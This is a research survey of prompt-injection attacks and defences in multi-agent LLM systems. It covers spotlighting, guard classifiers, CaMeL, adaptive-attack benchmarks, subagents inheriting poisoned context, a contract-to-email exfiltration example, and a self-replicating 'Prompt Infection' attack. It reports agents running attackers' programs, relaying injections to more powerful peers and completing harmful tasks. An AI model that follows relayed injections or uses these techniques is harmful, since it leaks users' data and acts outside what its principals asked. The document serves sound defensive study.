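# Moving prompt-injection defences from single language models into the messages between agents

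## Prompt injection, the defences built for one model, and how agents exchange messages

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its developer or user. The problem has existed since the first applications built on large language models, and grew more serious once developers began giving the models tools. An agent is a language model that can act through tools and exchange messages, usually with a fixed role. It may send email, edit files or make purchases, so an attacker who influences its text can also influence these actions.

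Developers increasingly put several agents to work on one job. A multi-agent system has two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another, often under an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In inter-agent injection, a prompt injection reaches an agent through a message from another agent, so an instruction planted in text that one agent reads can spread to the rest. Most existing protection does not cover this. Single-model defences, built and tested for one model reading untrusted text, may never inspect messages between agents. Researchers have therefore begun to place defences in the communication layer, the software and rules that carry, label, check and route those messages.

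### Why a language model can be injected

A language model receives commands and data in a single sequence of text, whereas conventional programs can take them through separate interfaces. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any web pages and tool results, and the model's own earlier output. The separators between these parts are themselves just text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace the prompt injection vulnerability to this arrangement, in which inputs with different levels of trust share one context and nothing isolates their privileges from one another.

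In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a visitor might tell a public library's assistant, set up to answer questions about opening hours, to forget the opening hours and write limericks. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. An ordinary visitor might ask whether the library closes for a local festival, and the assistant might open the festival's web page, where somebody has hidden a line asking any AI system to reply in limericks. The visitor did nothing unusual and may never learn why the assistant answered that way. An attacker with a more harmful goal can use the same method to leak files or delete messages if the agent has the right tools.

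Developers separate the passages in a model's input by labelling each with its role (system, user, tool and so on). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by style, which an attacker can choose, rather than by these labels, which the provider controls. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which label surrounded a passage. The training text was identical under every label, so a probe could learn only from the label's effect. They then ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the probe for "reasoning" with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attack success rose from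 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

### The families of single-model defence

Marking untrusted text is among the easiest defences to apply. The best-known version is spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for a rival framework, lists its variants as delimiting, datamarking and encoding. Delimiting puts special marks around the outside text, datamarking repeats a special character throughout it, and encoding rewrites it in a form that no longer looks like an ordinary sentence. The system prompt tells the model to treat the marked text as material to work on and never as a command.

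Developers can also warn the model in the prompt that retrieved text may contain commands and that it should ignore them. They can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text so that the real task comes last, which practitioners call prompt sandwiching. Both defences add a few words to the prompt and work only if the model complies.

A guard classifier is a separate model that detects injected instructions in text. It runs before or after the main model, and software blocks or removes whatever it flags. Most guard classifiers are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. They require no change to the main model, but they add delay and raise false alarms. MELON, a more elaborate detector, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the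 outside text.

Developers can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. Under an instruction hierarchy, they rank the sources of text (system, developer, user, tool output) and train the model to prefer the higher source when two conflict. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took this further for its model GPT-5.6. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train an automated attacker against a population of defending models that learned at the same time. It then used the attacker's output to train the production model. The run used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so few other developers could copy it. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it in this way.

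Structural isolation assumes that some injections will fool the model, so it prevents untrusted text from choosing actions. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan of tool calls. A quarantined model without tools reads the emails and web pages and returns values, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software checks those values against a security policy before any tool receives them. An injection may still corrupt a value and cause the assistant to book the wrong date, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

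These defences make agents less flexible. Many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it finds, such as following a project's configuration file or choosing its next step based on whether a page reports a delay. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and note that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out, which makes defences that ignore context look better than they are. None of the eight defences they tested combined trustworthiness, usefulness and low delay. Defences acting at the point of execution either took up to three times as long as the baseline or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex work. Those acting on the text ran quickly but failed against more sophisticated injections.

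### How the defences fare against adaptive attacks

Researchers usually score a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Each study sets its own definitions of "attempt" and "goal". Many early evaluations replayed a fixed list of known injections. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the injection with knowledge of the defence and revises it until it works.

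*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden content. The team had four kinds of attacker and, for each defence, used those it thought most likely to succeed.

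An attacker trained by reinforcement learning had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case the team tried against StruQ, a defence that trains the model to keep instructions apart from data. Against Data Sentinel, a detector built around a secret key, it got the model to perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The team ran the gradient attacker, which computes its changes from the model's internal weights, only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. The team also held a competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacker attempted. The search attacker succeeded in 69% of them, and the best single participant to attempt all 29 succeeded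 in 75%.

The search attacker uses a language model to propose and improve candidate attacks, with up to 800 queries per scenario. It ran on 80 samples from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and booking travel. The table compares the search attacker's success rates with those of AgentDojo's own fixed attack. The last column gives a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent's score on its ordinary tasks with each defence in place.

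| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
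| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack succeeds 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so testing a new defence on that pairing would have shown complete success even if the defence did nothing. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the agent's score on ordinary work almost in half. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a training defence that the table omits because it is a model in its own right, rose from a reported 2% under fixed attacks to 96% under the search.

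Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no protection over an undefended model. Their Gemini results support this, but on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger attack budget would close the gap, which is plausible but untested. They also excluded CaMeL and other designs that fix the plan in advance, because injected text that cannot alter the plan is guaranteed to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. The study therefore did not test structural isolation.

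Developers have since hardened their models considerably. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude now fall to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public competition. Their own automated attacker succeeded far more often. It had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, each time trying to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's blood pressure during a tutoring booking. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, resisted in 66% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10%, and three open-weight models in 1% each.

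Robustness also depended on which model devised the attacks. Within the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted every attack devised by the weaker Gemini Flash models and 87% of those devised by Argon itself. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so the figures describe the model alone, not Google's products. Harmless goals also remove one cue that a model could use to detect an attack, because the requested action doesn't look dangerous. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI call GPT-5.6 the company's most robust model to date, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

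Other results from 2026 disagree about which defence to prefer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found added instructions the most effective single defence it compared, though their effects on usefulness varied by model. Classifiers built for chat safety transferred poorly to injections embedded in an agent's surroundings. These results may differ from those of Nasr and colleagues because *INFUSE* used 56 fixed attack scenarios, and a warning that stops most attacks in a fixed set can still fail against an attacker who keeps revising. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. In campaigns of 500 rounds of direct injection, every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in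 15,000 attacks. That result does not carry over to agents in general, because catching protected information in the output is a narrower task than stopping an agent from taking a wrong action, but it does suggest looking for checks that work even after an injection has fooled the model.

### Why attack success rates cannot be ranked

Undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro has an attack success rate of 100% in the table above. In the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, its rate was 8.5%, the highest of 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Most of the difference between the two Gemini rates probably comes from how they were calculated. Dziemian and colleagues divided successful attacks by all attempts, about 272,000 from 464 participants. Nasr and colleagues measured the share of scenarios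 in which at least one of up to 800 queries succeeded.

Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success far above the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker would break about 99% of scenarios within 50 attempts. At 0.5%, the attacker would break 22% within 50 attempts and 80% within 320. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much harder than others.

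Studies also define success differently. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack normally had to trigger the harmful action and stay concealed in the agent's final reply. Kurakin and colleagues required the exact tool call with nearly exact arguments. Even within one study, the result depends on whether scenarios or submissions are counted. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' study collectively broke all 29 shared scenarios, but at most 2.4% of their submissions against MELON succeeded. On some models, their submissions succeeded more often with spotlighting than without it (43.7% against 28.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash). The defence did not necessarily cause this increase, because participants chose where to direct their effort and varied widely in skill.

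Attack success rates are even harder to interpret when a system has several agents. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems in *SoK*. Of the 44 whose main contribution was evaluation, 13 computed their own attack success rate, with different units and different conditions for success. One study may count agents, another messages, and another whole runs. A rate measured at the end of a run also cannot distinguish an injection that stopped at the first agent from one that passed through four before being blocked. Yang and colleagues ask future authors to name the unit and report each stage of the spread. Comparing a system with and without a defence is still meaningful within one study, but ranking results across studies is not.

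### How agents exchange messages

The pattern of permitted messages, which Yang and colleagues call communication topology, determines how far an injected instruction can travel. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. For example, a reader extracts facts from documents, an analyst interprets them, and a writer drafts the report from the analyst's interpretation without seeing the documents. In a star, every message passes through a central agent, usually the orchestrator. This agent is a convenient place for a check, but it is also the only one whose compromise exposes all the others. In an open graph, any agent may write to any other, so an instruction blocked on one path may arrive by another. Real systems mix these forms, for example in trees of orchestrators or teams of agents that debate and vote.

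How much history the agents share matters as much as which agents may write to which others. Under full sharing, every agent receives the whole transcript, so each later agent sees a planted instruction in its original words. Under partial sharing, an agent receives only the last message or a summary, which may omit the instruction or restate it in another agent's words with no sign of its origin. Some systems also keep a shared memory, from which agents can retrieve text long after the conversation that produced it. Several defences are therefore designed to preserve provenance, a record of where a message's content came from and which agents handled it.

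Two open protocols have become common for such exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results, even when different companies built them. Neelou and colleagues point out that both protocols widen the attack surface: an MCP server may impersonate another or offer a tool with a poisoned description, and A2A raises questions about message integrity and the other agent's identity.

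Which defences can be imposed depends on who owns the agents. A company that runs all its agents can require the same labels on every message, install guard classifiers anywhere, read all the logs and shut an agent down. It still has trust boundaries, though it controls both sides of them. These are points where text or authority passes between parties that should not trust each other by default, such as when a web-reading agent passes notes to an agent that can make payments. In a decentralised network, the agents have different owners, and no single party controls membership, routing or monitoring. A travel agency's agent may negotiate with a hotel's, which calls on a payment firm's, and none of the three owners can inspect the others' prompts or require them to use particular filters. Yang and colleagues found hardly any testing under such conditions. Of the 44 evaluation works, 42 fixed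 the membership before the run began, and the other two let agents create new ones, but only under a single administrator.

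## Why a filter at the entrance may not protect the agents behind it

A company that connects several agents can keep its existing defence and place it where the user's request arrives. The case for adding checks between the agents rests on four claims: injected text can enter after that point, agents follow instructions from one another more readily than from outside sources, text changes as agents pass it along, and a message can reach an agent with more power than the one that wrote it. Each claim has some evidence and faces a serious objection, and the four do not all call for the same defence.

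### Injected text can enter behind the filter

A guard classifier that inspects only the user's request never receives the material that agents open later, such as web pages, customer tickets and the instructions that come with third-party software.

In a simple test of the problem, described in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) hid a malicious instruction in a document as tiny white text on a white background. An ordinary user then asked a question that the document answered. When a single agent had access to both the document and the computer's command line, 15 of 18 models ran the attacker's program at least once. The researchers report that all 15 still answered the question correctly, so neither the request nor the reply would have alerted a filter at the system's edge.

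Text can also reach an inner agent without anyone sending it a message. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework in which an agent can create subagents. A new subagent may start with a copy of its parent's context, including the chat history. The researchers told the main agent to read a particular file and report its contents whenever a certain word appeared. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the rule, but when the word came up in its own conversation, it read the file and reported its contents.

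An injection in the parent's context would also spread this way, and deleting it from the parent later would not remove the copies. Cai and colleagues reproduced their attacks with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework. The frameworks Agent Zero and Hermes instead start each subagent from a prompt written for its role, so an injection spreads only if the parent includes it. A filter on messages between agents would also miss an injection that a subagent inherits in OpenClaw, so any defence of the communication layer has to cover what a new agent inherits.

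Filtering outside text wherever it enters, including every tool result, is a good answer to the first claim taken by itself, and it leaves the agents' own messages alone. But Nasr and colleagues found that filters have a high error rate under adaptive attack. An injection that gets through then travels as an agent's ordinary output, which nobody checks again. This approach also requires one party to install filters on every agent's inputs, which it can't do once another company runs some of the agents.

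### Agents may obey a peer where they would refuse a stranger

Cai and colleagues cite the study by Lupinacci and colleagues for a stronger claim, that models which resist a direct injection will carry out the same request when it comes from another agent. The study compared three arrangements. In the direct arrangement, the user sent the malicious request to an agent with command-line access. In the document arrangement, the same kind of agent found the request in a poisoned file. In the peer arrangement, one agent read the poisoned file and passed the command to a second agent, which ran it or refused. Only the second agent had command-line access, and the first agent knew this.

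The researchers tried six versions of the malicious prompt on each model, with up to three runs per version, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. Of the 18 models, 17 were vulnerable to the direct attack, 15 to the poisoned document and all 18 to the request from a peer.

The claim about models that resist and then give in therefore rests on very few models. Only Llama 4 resisted every direct attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the prompts in the document, but all three ran the program for a peer. The detailed results are more informative because they cover all 108 combinations of model and prompt. The attack succeeded in about 74% of them when sent directly, 58% through the document and 81% through a peer. Some models changed much more than the average. Claude Opus 4, for example, ran the program for two of the six prompts when a user sent them, one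 when it read them in a document, and five when a peer passed on the command.

Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, which they describe as the only relevant factor that changed. But the wording around the command changed too, and so did the system prompt. The direct and document prompts surrounded the command with urgent or overriding language, which may itself make a model more likely to refuse, while the second agent received the bare command. The second agent's system prompt also stated that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so running the command was the job its developer had assigned. In a fairer test, the user would have sent the bare command to an agent with the second agent's system prompt.

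In a smaller experiment in the same study, whether the second agent removed the attack or carried it out depended on what its tool allowed. The researchers replaced the full command line with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds, and retested three models. The direct and document attacks still worked on all three, because the models passed the attacker's extra text to the tool. But in the two-agent system, the second agent picked out the address, ignored the rest and did no harm. All three models failed again when the tool was a file-search program that can also start other programs. The models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have hardened their models since.

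Whatever the explanation, the second agent received an order that looked clean from a sender it had reason to obey. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that systems are usually designed so that subagents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. The survey adds that an attacker needs no access to the channel between agents, because the compromised agent relays the injection in its normal messages. Encrypting the channel or proving the sender's identity would not stop this, because the message does come from the agent it names.

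If misplaced trust is the cause, developers could train models to treat messages from other agents more cautiously. That would help little if the cause is that the suspicious wording has disappeared by the time the order arrives. In that case, the receiving agent needs information about where the order came from.

### Relaying and combining change the text

Agents seldom forward a whole document, so the last agent usually receives text that the filter at the entrance never checked. Yang and colleagues warn that a message's origin, purpose or authority can be lost when agents summarise, translate or delegate, even though each exchange is valid on its own. An agent that reads a file containing a hidden instruction may pass the instruction on as a finding, in its own plain prose.

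Messages can also cause harm in combination. Yang and colleagues single out a 2026 study by Nokimul Hasan Arif, Qian Lou and Mengxin Zheng of "conjunctive" attacks, which split a malicious prompt into fragments that looked less suspicious alone. The researchers tested the fragments both singly and together, so they could attribute the harm to the combination. Other work in Yang and colleagues' survey shows truthful reports leading a group of agents to a false belief. A filter that looks for malicious or untrue sentences would find none in those reports.

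Rewriting can also destroy an injection. A summary may leave it out, and an agent that needs only a date from a web page can pass on the date and drop everything else. In the network-address experiment, for example, the second agent needed one value from the message and used only that. Rewriting is most useful to an attacker when the receiving agent needs open-ended advice, such as what to do next.

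A second objection is that a classifier placed just before the final agent acts would receive the fragments together, if they all reach that agent's context. This would help against the conjunctive attacks, but less against an instruction that now reads as an ordinary finding, because the only thing wrong with the combined text may be its source.

### Authority can grow along the chain

Developers often divide agents by what they may do, so that one reads untrusted pages and has no dangerous tools, while another can send email or run code. This protects the system only if the first agent cannot get the second to act for it. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agent that read the poisoned file had no command line, but it got the agent that had one to act for it by sending a request. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with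 legitimate authority uses it for somebody who has none.

OpenClaw made matters worse by giving subagents far more power than their work required. Cai and colleagues found that a subagent received every tool except four for managing sessions, so even the subagent that told history jokes could have run commands and changed files. In one test, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose ran a program disguised as a music file and set it to start at every login. In another, a subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a fellow subagent because someone asked it to in conversation, although it had no authority over the other.

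These look like ordinary access-control failures, and access control would prevent many of them without inspecting messages. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each subagent's tools by role when its parent creates it. Software would check every tool call against the registry, and a parent could not grant a permission it lacked. The joke-teller would then have no command line, even if an injected instruction directed it to use one.

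Checking the registry is not always enough, because some agents need dangerous tools for their normal work. An agent that handles correspondence must be able to send email. The registry can confirm that the agent is allowed to send email, but not that an authorised person wanted this particular email sent. Developers can have the user confirm risky actions, as Hermes does for critical commands. Cai and colleagues object that this moves the security work to users, who may know nothing about computer security.

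### From a document to an email

In CFH-Hard, a set of tests from a 2026 study by Rishi Jha and colleagues, Yang and colleagues trace a route through all of these weaknesses. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. A made-up office example shows why the content can pass every check along such a route.

An employee asks a system to find the renewal date in a supplier's contract and email it to the finance team. The orchestrator sends the contract to a reader agent and plans to give the date to an email agent. Someone has added a passage to the contract that lists sending the company's internal price list to an outside address as a condition of renewal. The reader reports the date and the supposed condition. The orchestrator then adds a second email to the plan, containing the price list, so that the renewal can go ahead.

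| Place of the check | What it inspects | Why the text passes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | The employee's request | It is an ordinary request | The contract |
| Reader's input | The whole contract | Contracts are full of obligations, and this reads like another | What later agents will do with the passage |
| Reader to orchestrator | A short summary | It looks like a normal finding from a trusted agent | The original passage and its wording |
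| Orchestrator to email agent | An order to send the price list | The orchestrator may give such orders | That the idea and the address came from the contract |
| Email tool | Sender, recipient and attachment | The email agent may send files | That the employee asked for neither this file nor this recipient |

A good classifier might catch the passage at the reader's input, and a careful orchestrator might flag it. But if both fail, the later checks lack the information needed to expose the attack. A person reading the whole run would notice it at once, because the system sent a price list to a stranger when the employee wanted a date sent to finance.

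Software could make the same comparison if each message kept a record of where its contents came from. A rule that recipients must come from the employee or the company's address book would stop the second email even though the injection had gone undetected. CaMeL applies such rules to the plan of a single agent, but here the record of the address's source would have to survive two handovers between agents, one of which rewrites the text. The rule would also block some legitimate requests, such as a supplier's request to send the signed renewal to a new office.

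Closing this route would not secure the system, because the same passage might reach the email agent through shared memory or another agent's notes. Yang and colleagues caution that blocking one step proves little while another path to the same action remains open.

### Could every agent treat every message as untrusted?

A subagent receives its task in a message from another agent. The simpler remedy of telling each model to treat such messages like web pages, whose instructions it should not follow, would therefore prevent the email agent from accepting tasks from the orchestrator.

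Developers could instead set the level of trust by direction, so that orders from the orchestrator count as instructions and reports from its subagents count only as information. This would stop a crude injection, in which the reader repeats a command and the orchestrator follows it. It would not help in the contract example, because the orchestrator accepted a false report about what the renewal required as information and then gave a genuine order, which the email agent was right to follow under this rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training models to rank their sources. It finds that the method reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, and that researchers have evaluated it mainly on static models, not on deployed agents.

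A stricter approach keeps outside material in a separate context that cannot alter the agent's instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls this isolation effective but notes that it makes systems more complex and limits how well agents can combine information from different sources. Combining information is often the reason for using several agents. Isolation would most hinder the context-dependent tasks that Wang and colleagues describe.

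The email agent could also ask the employee to confirm each order. That is sensible for a payment or an unfamiliar recipient, but confirming every message would return much of the work the employee meant to delegate. Checks add less work when they depend on the action. Somebody can correct a mistaken summary later, so a system can let agents exchange summaries freely. It can still require proof of origin before anything leaves the company, because a sent email cannot be recalled.

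### Is the failure really multi-agent?

An attack on a system with several agents may have little to do with the number of agents. If one agent had both read the contract and sent the emails, it might still have sent the price list. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways interaction between agents can contribute to a security failure.

An inherited effect stays largely the same when researchers remove the interaction, as it would for that single agent. An interaction-amplified effect can occur with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely, more persistent, more harmful or wider in reach. Copying a poisoned context to every new subagent is probably an example. A composition-induced effect appears only when agents or steps combine, as with the fragments in the conjunctive attacks. A structurally multi-agent effect involves something that exists only between agents, such as collusion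 among agents that should vote independently, so it has no single-agent version to compare with.

Where a defence should go depends on whether the effect is inherited or composition-induced. A developer can reduce an inherited effect by strengthening the agent that acts, and checks on messages are then a backup at best. A developer cannot rely on a defence confined to one agent to stop a composition-induced effect, because that agent may never receive all the parts that combine to produce it.

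Few researchers have tested whether having several agents changes the effect of an attack. Among the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 21 examined effects that could be inherited or amplified, but only six of those compared the multi-agent system with a single agent. The other 15 tested the attack in a multi-agent system alone, or compared one such system with another. These 15 works show that their attacks worked, but not that having several agents made any difference. Of the 36 works that examined effects with no single-agent version, 12 varied the relation between agents that was supposed to cause the harm, which is only a slightly higher share.

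This makes the peer-trust results look weaker. For 15 of the 18 models, the poisoned document was enough to make a single agent run the program, so the failure did not require a second agent. A second agent may have made failure more likely, as the figures for Claude Opus 4 suggest. For the other three models, the document attack worked only with a second agent present, but the wording and the system prompt had also changed, so composition may not be the cause.

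### Comparing one agent with several

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements on the same harmful tasks, a comparison that most of the field leaves out. The tasks came from three benchmarks designed for single agents, with 100 in a web browser, 160 in writing code and 44 in operating a desktop computer. The researchers kept the scoring rules fixed and varied the agents' roles, the communication topology and how much of one another's work the agents could read. The attacker was a malicious user who stated the harmful request openly, so the tests involved no injected text.

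The table gives results for GPT-4o, the study's main model. "Harm" is the share of harmful tasks the system completed, and "ordinary" is its success rate on harmless ones. Each specialist holds only some of the tools, and a mesh is an open graph.

| Arrangement | Browser: harm | Browser: ordinary | Code: harm | Code: ordinary | Desktop: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
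| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
| The same, one step at a time | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |
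| Mesh with shared memory | 8.0% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 18.2% |

Across three environments, the 12 multi-agent arrangements did more harm than the single agent in 27 of 36 comparisons, less in seven and the same amount in two. In the browser, the largest increases came from dividing the tools among specialists. With two specialists, the share of harmful requests refused at the planning stage fell from 75% to 40%, and the system completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks. It also did slightly better at ordinary work, so a developer who tested only for usefulness would have chosen it over the safer single agent.

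Hagag and colleagues argue that this happens because a specialist told to fill in one field or click one button cannot tell what the whole task is for, while the orchestrator, which can, splits up the task without assessing it. In the code chain, the request passes from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, so a harmful goal may look like a normal specification by the time it reaches the coder. Only 8.1% of requests in this chain were refused at the planning stage. The explanation fits the numbers, though the study did not test it separately.

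In the browser, several arrangements were safer than a single agent. An orchestrator with one executor completed half as many harmful tasks, and fewer still when it directed the executor one step at a time. The mesh also completed fewer than the single agent, perhaps because each of its members knew the full goal and could refuse. Adding shared memory to the mesh kept its rate of harmful task completion at 8% and raised its performance on ordinary tasks to 97.6%. It was the only arrangement to beat the single agent on both measures in the browser.

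These gains are small, between two and seven tasks in 100, and chance or scoring errors could explain part of them. After an initial round of corrections, the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7% of those. They corrected these, but the unchecked logs probably contain more. On the desktop, the improvement from 4.5% to 2.3% is a single task out of 44. No multi-agent arrangement was safer in writing code. The rise from 10 harmful browser tasks to 38 is too large to be explained by chance or scoring errors.

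The model mattered as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and completed none of the coding ones. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at or below 7% in the browser. Replacing a single agent with two specialists raised the completion rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. Shared memory helped GPT-5.4 slightly and made both weaker models worse. A company that can choose its models may therefore avoid much of this problem by using better-trained ones, but it cannot choose the models behind other companies' agents.

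These results show that an agent's ability to refuse does not reliably carry over to a system built from it. They are also a reason to keep the entrance filter when adding others, because the harmful request arrived whole at the entrance, where a filter would have had a better chance of recognising it than any specialist further in. But an injection can enter elsewhere, and the safest browser designs might do worse against it, because a mesh gives planted text more routes between agents and shared memory lets more agents read it. Hagag and colleagues did not test injected text, so their browser results are not yet a reason to choose a mesh for agents that read documents from strangers.

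## Labelling messages by sender: the Prompt Infection experiments

Hagag and colleagues' attacker stated the harmful request openly. An earlier paper, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), studied an instruction hidden in a document that each agent passes on to the next. Lee and Tiwari applied five defences designed for a single model to the messages between agents, and added a sixth of their own, a label naming the agent that wrote each message.

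### An instruction that copies itself

An ordinary indirect injection reaches later agents only if the first agent's output happens to include it. Lee and Tiwari's version adds an instruction to repeat the whole text in the output, so the next agent receives it intact. The text also contains instructions for each agent to drop its assigned task and do a harmful one suited to its role and tools, along with a note to which the agent can add information.

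An attacker can use such a text to combine abilities that no single agent has. In the researchers' data-theft example, an agent that reads web pages picks up the text. An agent with database access then copies private records into the note, and an agent that can run code sends the note to the attacker. For a scam or a malicious link, the last agent skips the copying step and shows the user only the attacker's message, to hide the injection.

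### Spread through a chain

Lee and Tiwari built chains that began with an agent for reading emails, PDF files or web pages. Later agents, such as a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer, refined its output. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers paired each of 120 user instructions with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malware), for a total of 360 pairs. They tested data theft separately with invented personal records.

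An attack succeeded if the final agent produced the malicious output without revealing the injected text. Data theft required the reader agent to follow the injected instructions, the database agent to fetch the records and the coding agent to write code that sent them out. For comparison, the experiments included a simpler injection, which had the first agent pass a command to the second but did not copy itself further.

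When every agent could read the full message history, the self-copying text did better than the simpler injection at scams, malware and manipulated content, by 13.92% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. In data theft, it did better with three agents but worse in longer chains, by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari think that copying the text made an already complicated task harder.

When agents shared only part of the message history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, and the simpler injection seldom got past the second agent. A single agent could stop the self-copying attack by failing to pass the text on. When agents shared the full history, later agents could still read the text there. A developer can stop some injections by sharing less history, but an attacker can offset much of that protection by making the text copy itself.

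The attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the injection (66% of failures for the self-copying version, against 9% for GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5 more often confused the attacker's instructions with the user's, copied the text incompletely or did nothing. Its apparent resistance came partly from being bad at following instructions. Developers have since trained newer models to resist injection, so this ranking does not carry over to them.

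### Spread through a simulated town

A second experiment simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, which talked in random pairs. The researchers infected one agent by overriding its system instructions, which is easier than planting text in a document. The infecting prompt then spread through conversation. It reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, by turn 6.3 in a town of 20 and, on the same calculation, by about turn 11 in a town of 50. If each agent has one conversation per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so infecting all 50 would take at least six turns.

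The spread was roughly logistic, growing fast at first and slowing as more of the town's agents became infected. If *I* is the number of infected agents, *N* the population and *r* the rate at which an infected agent passes the text on, the standard equation is d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*N*). The last factor shrinks because infected agents increasingly meet others that already have the text.

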